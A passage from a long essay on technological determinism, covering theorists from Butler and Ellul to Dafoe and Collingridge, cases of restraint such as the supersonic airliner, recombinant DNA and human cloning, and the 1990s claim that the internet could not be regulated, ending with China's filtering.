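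The world total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The number available for use rose by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026, to about 9,745, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also under strain. In May, its review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, called this another blow to the bargain in which other countries forgo the bomb while the nuclear powers move towards disarmament. The countries without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their side so far. North Korea was the last to join the nuclear powers, with its first test in 2006.

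## Theories of runaway technology, and technologies that were stopped

York and Zuckerman, who blamed weapons laboratories for the arms race, were adding to a century-old argument about machines. Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, made an early version of it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life. He wrote that people breed them by keeping the useful ones and discarding the rest, which works faster than natural selection. Because more people every day were spending their lives tending machines, he thought machines would eventually rule people.

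Butler recommended destroying every machine at once. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he added, the objection proved that "the mischief is already done". The claim that it is already too late is hard to dispute in this form, because only destroying all the machines would refute it. Butler was at least half joking. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has taken his advice and destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years, a limit its people chose after years of arguing over whether to spare a type of mangle.

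Marx's 1847 remark about the hand-mill and the steam-mill was about what machines do to a society, while Butler asked where the machines themselves were heading. The main twentieth-century theorists took up both questions.

### Ellul and the sum of all techniques

Jacques Ellul, a French law professor and lay theologian, published *The Technological Society* in 1954. It is about "technique", by which he meant any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient one available. Technique includes machines, management, propaganda and police work. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) lists three conditions that make technique grow by itself in Ellul's account: people everywhere want innovations, every technical field has an organised body of workers, and each existing technique supplies material for new combinations. Growth continues while all three hold, and it makes little difference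 which individuals do the work.

Ellul also argued that people no longer really choose between methods. Someone who picks the most efficient one is only recording a measurement, and "a machine could effect the same operation".

Ellul accepted that any single technique can run into barriers, and that governments decide which research to fund. He claimed only that such decisions are insignificant compared with the sum of all techniques, which keeps growing. Winner shows that the cancelled projects readers often cite to refute Ellul therefore do not address his argument.

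But governments decide whether to permit particular technologies, such as a loom or a bomb, rather than technique as a whole. The claims they hear are about those particular technologies, so Ellul's theory doesn't support them even if it is correct. Winner has smaller criticisms, including that Ellul ignores the difference between discovering something in a laboratory and using it. That difference matters a good deal to governments because they have most of their influence after the discovery, when somebody needs a factory, a licence or a budget.

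### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

The American economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, made a more modest case. He thought the steam-mill had followed the hand-mill because there is "one and only one grand avenue of advance" in production, and a society has to pass through each stage to reach the next. He gave three pieces of evidence:

1. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, as if they were all working along one frontier.
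2. Technology makes few leaps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700.
3. Many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

He saw two constraints behind these, the knowledge of an age and what its workshops could make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but steam-powered industry had to wait until people could cast large iron cylinders accurately, and James Watt still had trouble fitting the piston.

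Heilbroner admitted that none of this was proof. The second point is sound but nearly a truism. Some steps must come before others, but that doesn't mean a society that has taken one step will take the next. Heilbroner also conceded that societies direct invention by what they reward. France and England tried making goods with interchangeable parts and abandoned the idea, but it flourished in America, where wages were high and the government paid for development.

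Simultaneous discovery is Winner's most interesting evidence, because scientists have used it to argue that refusing to take part is pointless. He retells the physicist Werner Heisenberg's account of the day in August 1945 when Heisenberg and other German scientists, held captive by the Allies, heard about Hiroshima. Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, was so distressed that the others feared he would harm himself. Heisenberg reasoned that Hahn bore no special responsibility, because if Hahn had not found fission, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later.

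Whether that reasoning holds depends on how many other people could and would do the work. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 30% chance of making a discovery within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If one laboratory refuses on principle, the chance falls only to 96%. With two laboratories, one refusal cuts it from 51% to 30%. If one government funds all ten, it can stop them all with a single decision. Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that a lone scientist's refusal rarely matters, but much weaker evidence about what governments can do.

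Heilbroner was cautious about the other half of Marx's remark, which concerned society. Because a technology needs a certain kind of workforce and supervision, he was sure that the computer would bring "the technician and the bureaucrat", but he could not say whether it would bring the capitalist or the commissar. He ended by treating determinism as a problem of one period, in which market economies had set technical change loose while the public bodies that might guide it were still rudimentary. He thought the problem would last until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967.

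### Winner on drift and sleepwalking

Winner thought "determinism" was often the wrong word. He preferred "technological drift", by which he meant that people release many innovations for narrow reasons and nobody decides where they all lead.

He illustrates it with the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s. The machines let them round up the herd in a single operation, so they stopped spending the winter close to the animals, which went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost cash, and many families had to sell their reindeer and give up herding. Within a few years a fairly equal society became unequal, which none of the herders had intended when they chose to use snowmobiles.

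Some of these effects are easy to foresee, such as cities getting noisier. Winner argued that modern societies avoid asking about such effects in advance because they expect a new technology to do more than its makers intended and welcome the surprises as progress. He called this a "voluntary determinism".

Two further ideas explain why drift is hard to reverse. The first, the technological imperative, is that a device works only if people supply everything it needs, so choosing the car also means choosing roads, fuel supplies and repair shops. Winner compares this to having a child, which commits the parents to many later decisions. The second is reverse adaptation, in which people change their goals to suit the means they have. American colleges adopted multiple-choice entrance tests that a computer could mark, and teachers then neglected writing because the tests did not measure it. Large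 organisations do the same when they finish one task and look for another to keep their equipment and staff busy.

Winner concluded that "somnambulism (rather than determinism)" describes modern politics. He wrote that people now behave towards technology much as if the delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 to write the American constitution had slept through the convention. He thought technology was out of control mainly because people had stopped making choices about it.

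Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had regretfully declined to oppose the hydrogen bomb, later wrote that technology was no juggernaut, since people could tear it down and modify it at will. Langdon Winner called this idea "almost pure fantasy". He did not think it would be easy to start again, because people rely on existing systems for food, heat and work. He suggested disconnecting some systems temporarily to find out what depended on them, a method he named "epistemological Luddism".

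The weakness of Winner's account is that when people seem to have stopped choosing, a few people may have chosen for everyone else. Winner notices this when he writes about the owner of a fleet of supertankers. People who have stopped choosing need to be made aware of the choice, but people who were overruled, like the hand-loom weavers of the 1830s, already know about it and need votes or bargaining power.

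### Momentum, and the critics of determinism

Thomas Hughes developed his idea of technological momentum in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry. In 1913 the firm BASF began making ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at very high pressure. During the First World War the German government needed ammonia for explosives and backed a huge second plant. After the war, BASF had engineers and equipment suited to high-pressure chemistry and needed new work for them. It turned to methanol and then, after merging into IG Farben, to making petrol from coal.

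Around 1930 oil became so cheap that IG Farben's synthetic petrol lost money. The firm's directors considered giving it up but kept going, and in December 1933 they signed a contract in which the new Nazi government guaranteed them a price. Hughes thought that twenty years of commitment to one kind of chemistry helped to explain why the firm came to terms with the Nazis. The directors could still have stopped in 1933, but they would have had to write off the plants and waste their engineers' skills. Hughes therefore took a middle position, arguing that society shapes a young technological system more than the system shapes society, but that the balance shifts the other way as the system grows.

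The social-construction school, which formed in the 1980s, attacked the idea that technology develops along a single path. Its best-known example is the bicycle, from a 1984 article by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. Athletic young men in the 1870s saw the high-wheeled bicycle as fast and daring, while many other people saw it as dangerous and could not ride it. Inventors first offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders using it began to win races. The modern bicycle emerged from what these different groups wanted, so nobody could have predicted it from engineering alone.

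Pinch and Bijker's example is convincing about the design of the bicycle. It is weaker against Heilbroner, who could reply that bicycles of some sort appeared in several countries once workshops could make light metal wheels. In a 1993 article, Winner objected that the school studied the groups that had a say in a design and overlooked those that had none. The school's main conclusion, that technology and society shape each other, has since spread well beyond history departments. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), an essay on search technology, uses it to criticise reformers who accept AI as inevitable and try only to moderate or delay the harm.

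Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "determinism". In a 1990 article on Marx, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished a law-like meaning, a normative meaning, and a third that refers to technology's unintended effects. Ellul fits the normative kind, and Winner's idea of drift fits the third. Bimber argued that only the law-like kind deserves the name, since the normative kind describes a culture devoted to efficiency and the third describes the limits of foresight. By that standard even Marx was not a technological determinist, because in his theory human needs and the pursuit of profit drive people to improve their machines.

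Sally Wyatt, a scholar of technology, pointed out in 2008 that academics had rejected technological determinism while managers and ministers went on using it, for instance to explain why they had to close a factory. She thought researchers should study how people use determinism to justify decisions, rather than just correct them. Her point is useful for reading political speeches, but it doesn't show whether a particular speaker was wrong. A manager who says that technology forces him to close a factory may want an excuse and may also be right that his competitors would ruin him if he kept it open.

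### Dafoe's answer: competition

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended part of determinism. He argued that determinists and their critics could both be right, but at different scales. Over a few years in one country, a historian sees people choosing between designs. Over centuries and across many countries, those choices may matter much less, because military and economic competition eliminates societies that choose badly. A state that refuses a powerful weapon or a productive machine may lose a war, lose its trade, or copy its rivals before either happens.

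Japan's history illustrates how foreign threats can speed up the adoption of technology. From the 1630s its rulers tightly restricted foreign contact, and for two centuries the country's firearms hardly changed. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had railways, a conscript army and a steam navy. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad analyzed two hundred years of data on technology adoption and found that countries took up new technology faster when power was spread among more rivals. They suggest that leaders do so to avoid attack or coercion.

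This turns the rivalry claim into a theory of history, and it explains why determinism can look true even though no machine has a will of its own. It also implies that the pressure to adopt a technology depends on how much a country loses by refusing it. If a technology adds one percentage point a year to growth, a country that refuses it will, other things being equal, have an economy half the size of its rival's after seventy years. If it adds a tenth of a point, the gap will be about 7%, which a government may well accept.

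Nuclear weapons are hard to reconcile with Dafoe's theory. They give a state about as large a military advantage as it can get, yet most states that could have built them did not. He could answer that many of these states had a nuclear-armed ally, and that seventy or eighty years is a short time. But if the theory holds only over centuries, it offers little help to a government planning for the next ten years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly argues that determinism in AI forecasts helps identify hard physical limits and likely paths but misses the moments when particular people could change the outcome.

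### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why those moments are easy to miss. While a technology is new, a government could change it cheaply but doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), this idea became a "mantra" for technological disruption in general.

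Collingridge said only that late control is expensive, although people often quote his dilemma as if it proved that governments must always be too late. He advised governments to accept that they would be ignorant at the start, and to favour technologies they could later alter or abandon without great loss. By this reasoning, a cheap power station that takes two years to build is a safer choice than a better one that takes ten and locks in a whole industry.

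Leaded petrol is an exception to both halves of the dilemma. Public-health scientists in the United States warned against it in 1925, two years after it went on sale, so the danger was foreseeable. Fifty years later, governments began to remove it even though nearly every car used it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The late controls worked, but several generations of children had already breathed in the lead.

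### The American supersonic airliner

The supersonic transport, or SST, is the clearest case of a government giving up a technology that prominent people had declared inevitable. President Kennedy announced the programme to Air Force cadets in June 1963. Time magazine linked the date to Pan American's announcement a day earlier that it had ordered six Concordes, the supersonic airliner Britain and France were developing. According to *Going Nowhere Fast*, in Invention & Technology, Kennedy said privately, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle." The rivalry probably hastened a decision that officials had been preparing for some time.

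Most of the objections came from physics and could be worked out in advance. An aircraft creates a sonic boom along the ground for as long as it flies faster than sound, and *Advice and Dissent* (2019) describes the affected strip as tens of miles wide. If the strip is 50 miles wide, one supersonic flight across the United States would expose about 120,000 square miles, roughly the area of New Mexico. In 1964 the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months, making up to eight booms a day, and about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

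The economics were also fragile. Kennedy specified a 350,000-pound aircraft carrying a 35,000-pound payload. If the structure came out 17,500 pounds too heavy, or 5% of the aircraft's total weight, the airline would lose half its payload.

President Nixon approved the American supersonic airliner in September 1969, and Aviation Week (1969) welcomed the decision as "loud and clear". According to American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane*, his own advisory panel had generally found the aircraft economically and environmentally unsound, but the Department of Transportation withheld the panel's report until a congressman had it published. That December The Spectator (1969) predicted that the aircraft would be built whatever the objections, because the Americans could not bear to watch the Russians, the British and the French build one without them. It quoted a Boeing vice-president who hoped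 to "get back in control of the situation", and commented that such people considered any situation in which America did not lead to be out of control.

Opponents included a citizens' league against the sonic boom, many economists, and Senator William Proxmire, who disliked the expense. Nixon welcomed a House vote for the programme and promised that production would not begin until all environmental concerns were satisfied. The Senate still voted 51 to 46 on 24 March 1971 to end the funding. The House tried to revive the programme in May, but Boeing said that restarting would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate refused.

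The government was paying most of the development costs because private investors would not, so the programme ended when Congress stopped funding it, and no ban was needed. Airlines also had a good substitute in the Boeing 747, which had entered service in January 1970 and could carry far more people at a much lower cost per seat.

The rivalry claim correctly predicted that the Soviet Union and the Anglo-French partnership would build supersonic airliners, but it was wrong about what would follow. The Soviet aircraft carried passengers for less than a year. Only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, and British and French taxpayers bore nearly all of the development cost. American manufacturers dominated the world market for the next two decades with slower aircraft, so the United States lost little by leaving supersonic airliners to its rivals.

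In July 1972, sixteen months after the vote, Vice-President Spiro Agnew still told a convention of printers that "there will be SST's. And Super SST's." Winner quotes the speech as an example of faith in progress. Agnew may yet be right. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation authorities to lift America's 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land, and several companies are working on quieter designs.

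### Recombinant DNA

Winner found little evidence that scientists had ever held back their own work because it might do harm. The best-known exception began in the early 1970s, when biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to give *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

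In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two types of experiment until they knew more about the risks. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments with greater possible danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous ones at all. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the work, issued binding guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as experience suggested that the bacteria were safer than people had feared.

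Opponents of strict laws usually warned that such laws would drive this research to other cities, to private companies or abroad. Few claimed that nobody could stop it. Scientists used the warning in 1977 to argue against bills in Congress, none of which passed. Some local restrictions did take effect. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months while a panel of residents studied the risks, then let them continue under rules slightly stricter than the national ones. The city later became one of the world's centres of biotechnology.

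Several things made the pause easy to keep. The field was small, its members knew one another, and a few public agencies funded most of them. The pause covered only some experiments and lasted less than a year. Once weakened bacteria were available, researchers had a safer way to do much of what they wanted. The pause is therefore good evidence that scientists can delay and redirect a promising technology, but not that they could have given it up. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria.

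Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was setting up a secret programme to use the new genetics in biological weapons, and almost nobody at the conference knew about the programme. The Asilomar rules bound people who published their work and needed grants, so they did not restrain the weapons research. Dafoe's argument applies much better to the weapons programme, whose managers assumed that the Americans must be doing the same, although the United States had given up biological weapons in 1969.

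### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Predictions of human clones followed at once. The Princeton biologist Lee Silver argued in *Remaking Eden* (1997) that parents' wishes and a worldwide market would defeat any government's attempt to restrict the new reproductive technologies. Panos Zavos, a fertility specialist who planned to clone a baby for an infertile couple, said in 2001 that the genie was out of the bottle. The next year a company founded by a religious sect that believes in visitors from space announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, but it never presented her.

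Nearly thirty years after Dolly the sheep, nobody has shown convincing evidence of a cloned human being. Many countries have banned human cloning. Britain did so in 2001, within three weeks of a court finding a gap in the existing law. The United States has no federal ban. The House of Representatives passed one twice, but the Senate could not agree on whether to let scientists clone embryos for research. Some states prohibit cloning and others do not, so the law cannot be the main reason why no human is known to have been cloned there.

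Danger and weak demand do more to explain why nobody is known to have cloned a person. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. A doctor who tried this with women would expect many miscarriages and perhaps badly ill children. Few people want a clone, and infertile couples can use IVF and donated eggs or sperm. Researchers who wanted cloned embryos as a source of stem cells also got a substitute in 2007, when two teams turned ordinary human skin cells into cells with similar abilities.

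The related case of human gene editing shows that a ban can limit the use of a technology even when someone breaks it. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, against Chinese rules and an almost universal consensus among scientists. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. When people say that a technology is unstoppable, they often mean that one determined person can break the rule, as he did. But most bans aim to prevent widespread use, and other clinics did not follow him.

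### Studies that collect cases of restraint

These three cases are famous, so they may not be typical. Researchers have tried to gather a wider range. In 2022 Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, published a list of technologies that people had slowed or avoided despite apparent advantages, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Her colleagues then studied some of them in a project on "resisted technological temptations". Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, made a similar survey the same year in *Paths Untaken*. He argued that people underestimate restraint because a technology that nobody built leaves little trace, while failures of control become well known.

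Both looked for cases in which somebody had held back. This is a sensible way to answer the claim that restraint never happens, since one clear example refutes it, but it cannot show how often restraint succeeds. Estimating that would require a list of attempts chosen regardless of outcome, including failures such as Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery.

If a technology was expensive, dangerous or unpopular, its absence may show only that few people wanted it, not that they resisted a temptation. The supersonic airliner and human cloning both have this problem. Maas meets a related difficulty in *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects surprising differences between the technologies of premodern societies. He thinks they show that the possible paths are "broader and more numerous than we'd naively assume", and he favours admitting such evidence generously, while asking how far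 it applies to modern conditions. Dafoe's theory gives a reason to doubt that it applies, because many premodern societies had little contact with rivals who might have punished an unusual choice, and few modern states are so isolated.

The most persuasive cases are therefore those in which the benefit was large and people still held back. One such case on Grace's list is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, which has yet to be licensed. This common throat bacterium can lead to fatal heart disease and kills around half a million people a year, most of them in poor countries. In a small American trial in the 1960s, several vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever, the illness the vaccine was meant to prevent. In 1979 the US Food and Drug Administration prohibited vaccines containing material from these bacteria. It repealed the rule only in 2006, long after scientists had found ways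 to leave out the parts of the bacterium they suspected of causing the harm.

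## The internet, from the 1990s to today

In the 1990s, many people concluded that governments had no tool comparable to licensing for stopping anything on the internet. This unenforceability claim was close to conventional wisdom for some years. Nobody needed a licence to put up a page, whereas a company needs one to sell a vaccine, which is why the American rule against vaccines made from group A streptococcus lasted 27 years.

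### Why the network seemed to defeat law

The claim drew on real features of the network. A computer sends a message over the internet in small packets, each labeled with its destination. Machines called routers pass the packets along, each choosing the next step from the routes it knows. If somebody cuts a cable, the routers send the packets another way. *History of the Internet*, a lecture by the engineer Bradner, traces this idea to Cold War research on a military network that could survive a first strike.

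Routers use a packet's address to reach a machine, but in the 1990s the address did not reliably show which country the machine was in. A website whose name ended in ".uk" could run on a computer anywhere, and its owner usually didn't know where the visitors were. Routers also forwarded packets without checking what they contained or who had sent them.

Copying was also nearly free. Customs officers could take banned books out of circulation by seizing them, but police who deleted a banned file left identical copies on other machines.

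### Gilmore, Barlow, and Johnson and Post

The best-known version of the claim is a remark by John Gilmore, a programmer who helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group: "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." Quote Investigator's *Quote Origin* (2021) finds it in print in 1993, in a book by Howard Rheingold and then in Time magazine. An *Internet Quotation Appendix* (1999) reports that Gilmore said he had never found where he first made the remark.

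Gilmore explained his slogan in more modest terms. He was talking about Usenet, a system of discussion groups in which each computer passed messages on to its neighbours. If one computer refused to carry certain messages, they arrived through another. He also had packet routing in mind, but admitted that routers only recover when someone shuts down a whole machine, and "don't redirect around selective censorship". He thought the remark had since become truer in a wider sense, because users copy and republish whatever someone tries to suppress. In that sense it is a prediction about people, and depends on how many care enough to copy the material.

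John Perry Barlow, another founder of the same group, was a former cattle rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist. On 8 February 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a telecommunications law that included the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send "indecent" material to children online. Barlow replied the same day from Davos, Switzerland. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told governments that they had no moral right to rule cyberspace, nor "any methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He called it "an act of nature", a plain statement of the idea that technology is autonomous. He listed seven countries, including China, France and the United States, that he said were putting up guard posts at its frontiers, and predicted that the posts would work only "for a small time".

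Near the end of his declaration, Barlow conceded that the people of cyberspace still accepted "your rule over our bodies". That concession undermines most of his argument, because governments can arrest the people who run and use the internet, and can usually seize their money too.

Two law professors, Johnson and Post (1996), made the most careful version of the claim in *Law And Borders*. They argued that a government could not inspect electronic messages at its border because there were too many, and noted that American customs officers had already given up trying. Filters would also fail, because a determined user could make his connection appear to come from somewhere else. A government might instead claim authority over any website its residents could open, as Minnesota's attorney general had done with foreign gambling sites. But then Singapore or Iraq could claim the same authority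 over American companies, and every website would have to obey every country's laws at once.

Johnson and Post concluded that a government could keep out particular material only by cutting its people off from the network, and losing the trade, or by imposing its rules on the whole world. They recommended that governments treat cyberspace as a separate place and mostly defer to its users' rules, provided those rules did not harm the vital interests of outsiders. They hedged their prediction, saying that border controls would probably prove futile "at least in countries that hope to participate in global commerce".

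### Two replies

Jack Goldsmith, a law professor, thought Johnson and Post had misunderstood how governments enforce laws anywhere. In *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998), he pointed out that the island of Tobago could pass a law binding the whole world, but could enforce it only against people who were in Tobago or had property there, or whom other countries would hand over. Most website owners therefore had little to fear from most countries' laws.

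Goldsmith argued that a government could regulate a foreign website indirectly, by acting on people and equipment at home. It could punish users, make internet providers block material, set rules for hardware and software, or forbid banks to handle the payments. None of this would stop everyone, but "regulation need not be perfect in this sense to be effective". Some fifteen-year-olds get into bars with fake identity cards, but people don't conclude from this that drinking ages are pointless. A rule is effective if it makes the forbidden thing expensive or troublesome enough for the government's purpose.

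Both sides used the case of CompuServe, an American online service. In December 1995 the Bavarian authorities threatened to prosecute it for carrying discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them worldwide, which was the result Johnson and Post feared. Goldsmith added that the company soon gave its German customers software for blocking the groups themselves, and started looking for a way to filter them in Germany only. He expected such spillovers to shrink as filtering improved.

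Post (2002) replied that Goldsmith had overlooked scale. Legal rules designed for occasional cross-border disputes may not work when almost everything anyone publishes crosses every border. This is a fair objection to Goldsmith's view that the internet raised no new legal problem, but it doesn't show that a government cannot enforce its laws at home.

Lawrence Lessig, then at Harvard Law School, agreed that the internet of the 1990s was hard to regulate, but denied that it had to stay that way. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (Lessig, 2000) summarises his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. Governments found the internet hard to regulate because its software did not show who people were or what they were sending. People had written that software and could write more. To get paid and stop piracy, businesses were already adding ways to identify customers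 and label content, and governments could use the same tools.

Lessig feared this change. He thought no idea was more dangerous to liberty online than the belief that the network's design guaranteed it, because people who believed this would see no need to defend it. If he was right, the claim that laws couldn't be enforced online was partly what Merton called a suicidal prophecy, one that helps prevent what it predicts. It is hard to find much evidence of this, though. Advertisers and shops would have wanted to identify their customers whatever Barlow's readers believed. By the time *Code v2* (Lessig, 2006) appeared, the idea that governments couldn't regulate life online had faded.

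### What the claim did in Washington

The Communications Decency Act began as a proposal by Senator James Exon. In August 1995, Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden offered an alternative that became Section 230 of the Communications Act. It barred courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it protected services that removed offensive material in good faith.

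In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Text of Debate and Roll Call Vote from HR 1978* (1995), Cox said that there was "just too much going on" on the internet for federal regulators to be effective. Wyden added that the network was worldwide and that not even a "Federal Internet censorship army" could keep offensive material from children. Bob Goodlatte said that services such as Prodigy, which carried more than 60,000 messages a day, could not possibly edit them all. Besides arguing that such controls could not be enforced, the speakers thought that parents should decide what children saw and that the filtering software already on sale would work better. Cox also warned that federal regulation would slow the technology down.

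A New York court ruling prompted the amendment. The court had just held that Prodigy could be liable in a $200 million libel case because it screened its users' messages, whereas another court had let off CompuServe, which did not screen messages. Cox thought this perverse, since it punished companies for trying to keep their services clean. But the ruling does not fit well with the claim that the internet was beyond the law's control. Companies with offices in America needed protection from American courts because those courts could make them pay damages.

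The Cox–Wyden amendment (Congressional Record, 1995) left federal criminal law and copyright in force. In 1998 Congress went further on copyright, requiring online hosts that wanted protection from lawsuits to remove infringing material when the copyright owner complained. The same companies handled the same volume of postings, so volume cannot explain why Congress asked much less of them about libel. The House passed the amendment with only four votes against. Negotiators from the two chambers then put both the amendment and Exon's criminal penalties into the final law, so in the same act Congress both accepted and ignored the claim of unenforceability.

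In June 1997, in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions of the Communications Decency Act. It found that they were vague and that, in protecting children, they suppressed a great deal that adults had a right to say and read. Citron and Richards, in *Four Principles for Digital Expression (You Won't Believe #3!)*, say that the Court "rhapsodized" about what the internet could do for free expression. Opponents had also argued that the act could not work because so much pornography came from abroad, but the justices said in a footnote that they did not need to decide this. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote separately, called cyberspace "malleable" and expected that websites would one day be able to check their visitors' ages.

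Five days after the judgment, the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which told governments to let private companies lead. Reagle (1997), in *W3C Activities Related to the US "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce"*, reprints the text. The administration argued that attempts to regulate were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", and that the structure of the internet made it difficult to charge tariffs on anything delivered electronically. It wanted countries to agree quickly on a tariff-free internet, before they imposed tariffs and before interests grew up to defend them. (Oppenheimer and his colleagues had used the same reasoning in 1946 to hurry control along. Here it was a reason to hurry in the other direction.)

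*Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter, reports that many businesses and trade associations contributed to the policy, and that Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge of it, described it as a commitment by government not to act. Magaziner still held this view after he left the White House. *Magaziner on Net Censorship* (D'Amico, 1999) quotes him telling a conference in Munich, "You can't censor the Internet or enact centralized rules on it. It doesn't work." Germany's interior minister, Otto Schily, also favoured self-regulation by the industry, but told the same conference that government was "obliged to protect the rights of its citizens".

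The administration was much more confident that law could work on copyright. The Framework called for strong international treaties against piracy, even though copying was what the internet made easiest. It also supported encryption systems that would let the police recover the keys. If officials had believed that the network's design made law unenforceable, they would have given up on these two goals first. They seem to have used the claim where they already wanted little regulation, mostly because they expected online trade to reach tens of billions of dollars within a few years. They seem to have dropped it where film studios or the police wanted more regulation. The claim probably made the policy easier to defend, but there is little sign that it determined the policy.

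### Yahoo in a French court

In 2000 a French judge put the claim that the internet was beyond control to a technical test. Yahoo's American website carried auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which French law forbids displaying for sale. A French anti-racist group and a French Jewish student group sued, and in May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to keep people in France away from the auctions. Yahoo replied that it could not, because it could not tell where its visitors were.

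Gomez asked three experts whether this was true: Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic rules for sending packets; Ben Laurie, a British programmer; and François Wallon, a French engineer. They reported in November that a website could trace about 70% of users in France to the country by their addresses. Customers of America Online were one exception, since their addresses made them appear to be in Virginia. If Yahoo also asked the remaining visitors where they were, the share it could identify would approach 90%. Cerf did not support this second step, because people could lie and because he thought the question intrusive. The day after the report, Laurie published an apology, saying that anyone who wanted to could easily evade the system.

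The judge thought 90% was enough. He had also noticed that Yahoo showed visitors from France advertisements in French, so it was already guessing visitors' locations for advertising. He gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day. In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions everywhere, but denied that the judgment was the reason. It also asked American courts to declare the French order unenforceable in the United States. It won at first but lost on appeal in 2006.

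Goldsmith's account fits the case well, because Yahoo had a subsidiary in France. The case also partly supports Johnson and Post, because one country's law ended up changing what people in every other country could buy on the site. Better filtering didn't prevent this, since the company found a single rule simpler. Websites now locate visitors by country much more accurately than in 2000, largely because advertisers and film distributors pay for the service.

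Online gambling, which Johnson and Post had used as their example of a hopeless case, turned out much as Goldsmith predicted. In 2006 Congress banned banks and card companies from processing payments to illegal gambling sites. PartyGaming, a Gibraltar company that earned most of its money from Americans, lost more than half its stock-market value in a day and stopped serving them. Some privately owned rivals kept serving Americans until US prosecutors seized their web addresses in 2011.

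### China and the Jell-O remark

On 8 March 2000 President Clinton said that China's attempt to control the internet was "like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall", and wished its government good luck. He was trying to persuade Congress to make normal trade relations permanent as part of China's entry into the World Trade Organization. His government had signed the underlying agreement four months earlier, so the remark helped to win support for a decision he had already made. It reassured people worried about Chinese repression that trade and technology would deal with it.

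China's filter works at the places where its networks meet the rest of the world. There are only a few of these gateways, and state-owned companies run them. Suppose someone in Shanghai tries to open a banned newspaper's website:

1. His computer first asks for the numerical address that goes with the newspaper's name. Equipment at the gateway sees the name and sends back a false address, which arrives before the true one.
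2. If he already knows the true address, routers at the gateway discard packets going to it.
3. If the newspaper shares an address with sites that the government allows, the equipment looks for its name in the opening message of the connection and breaks the connection off.
4. If he uses a virtual private network (VPN), which wraps his traffic in encryption and sends it through a computer abroad, the equipment looks for patterns typical of such services and blocks the computers it identifies.

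Packets can route around a broken cable between Shanghai and California, but every route goes through a gateway. Inside China, the government relies on the method Goldsmith described. It licenses Chinese internet companies and holds them responsible for what their users post, so the companies employ large numbers of people to delete posts.

Many Chinese people get round the filter, as Johnson and Post said a determined user could. But censorship can still work when people have a way around it, as Yuyu Chen and David Yang found in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). Between 2015 and 2017 they followed about 1,800 students at two leading universities in Beijing and gave some of them free use of a tool for reaching blocked websites. Nearly half of those given the tool never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

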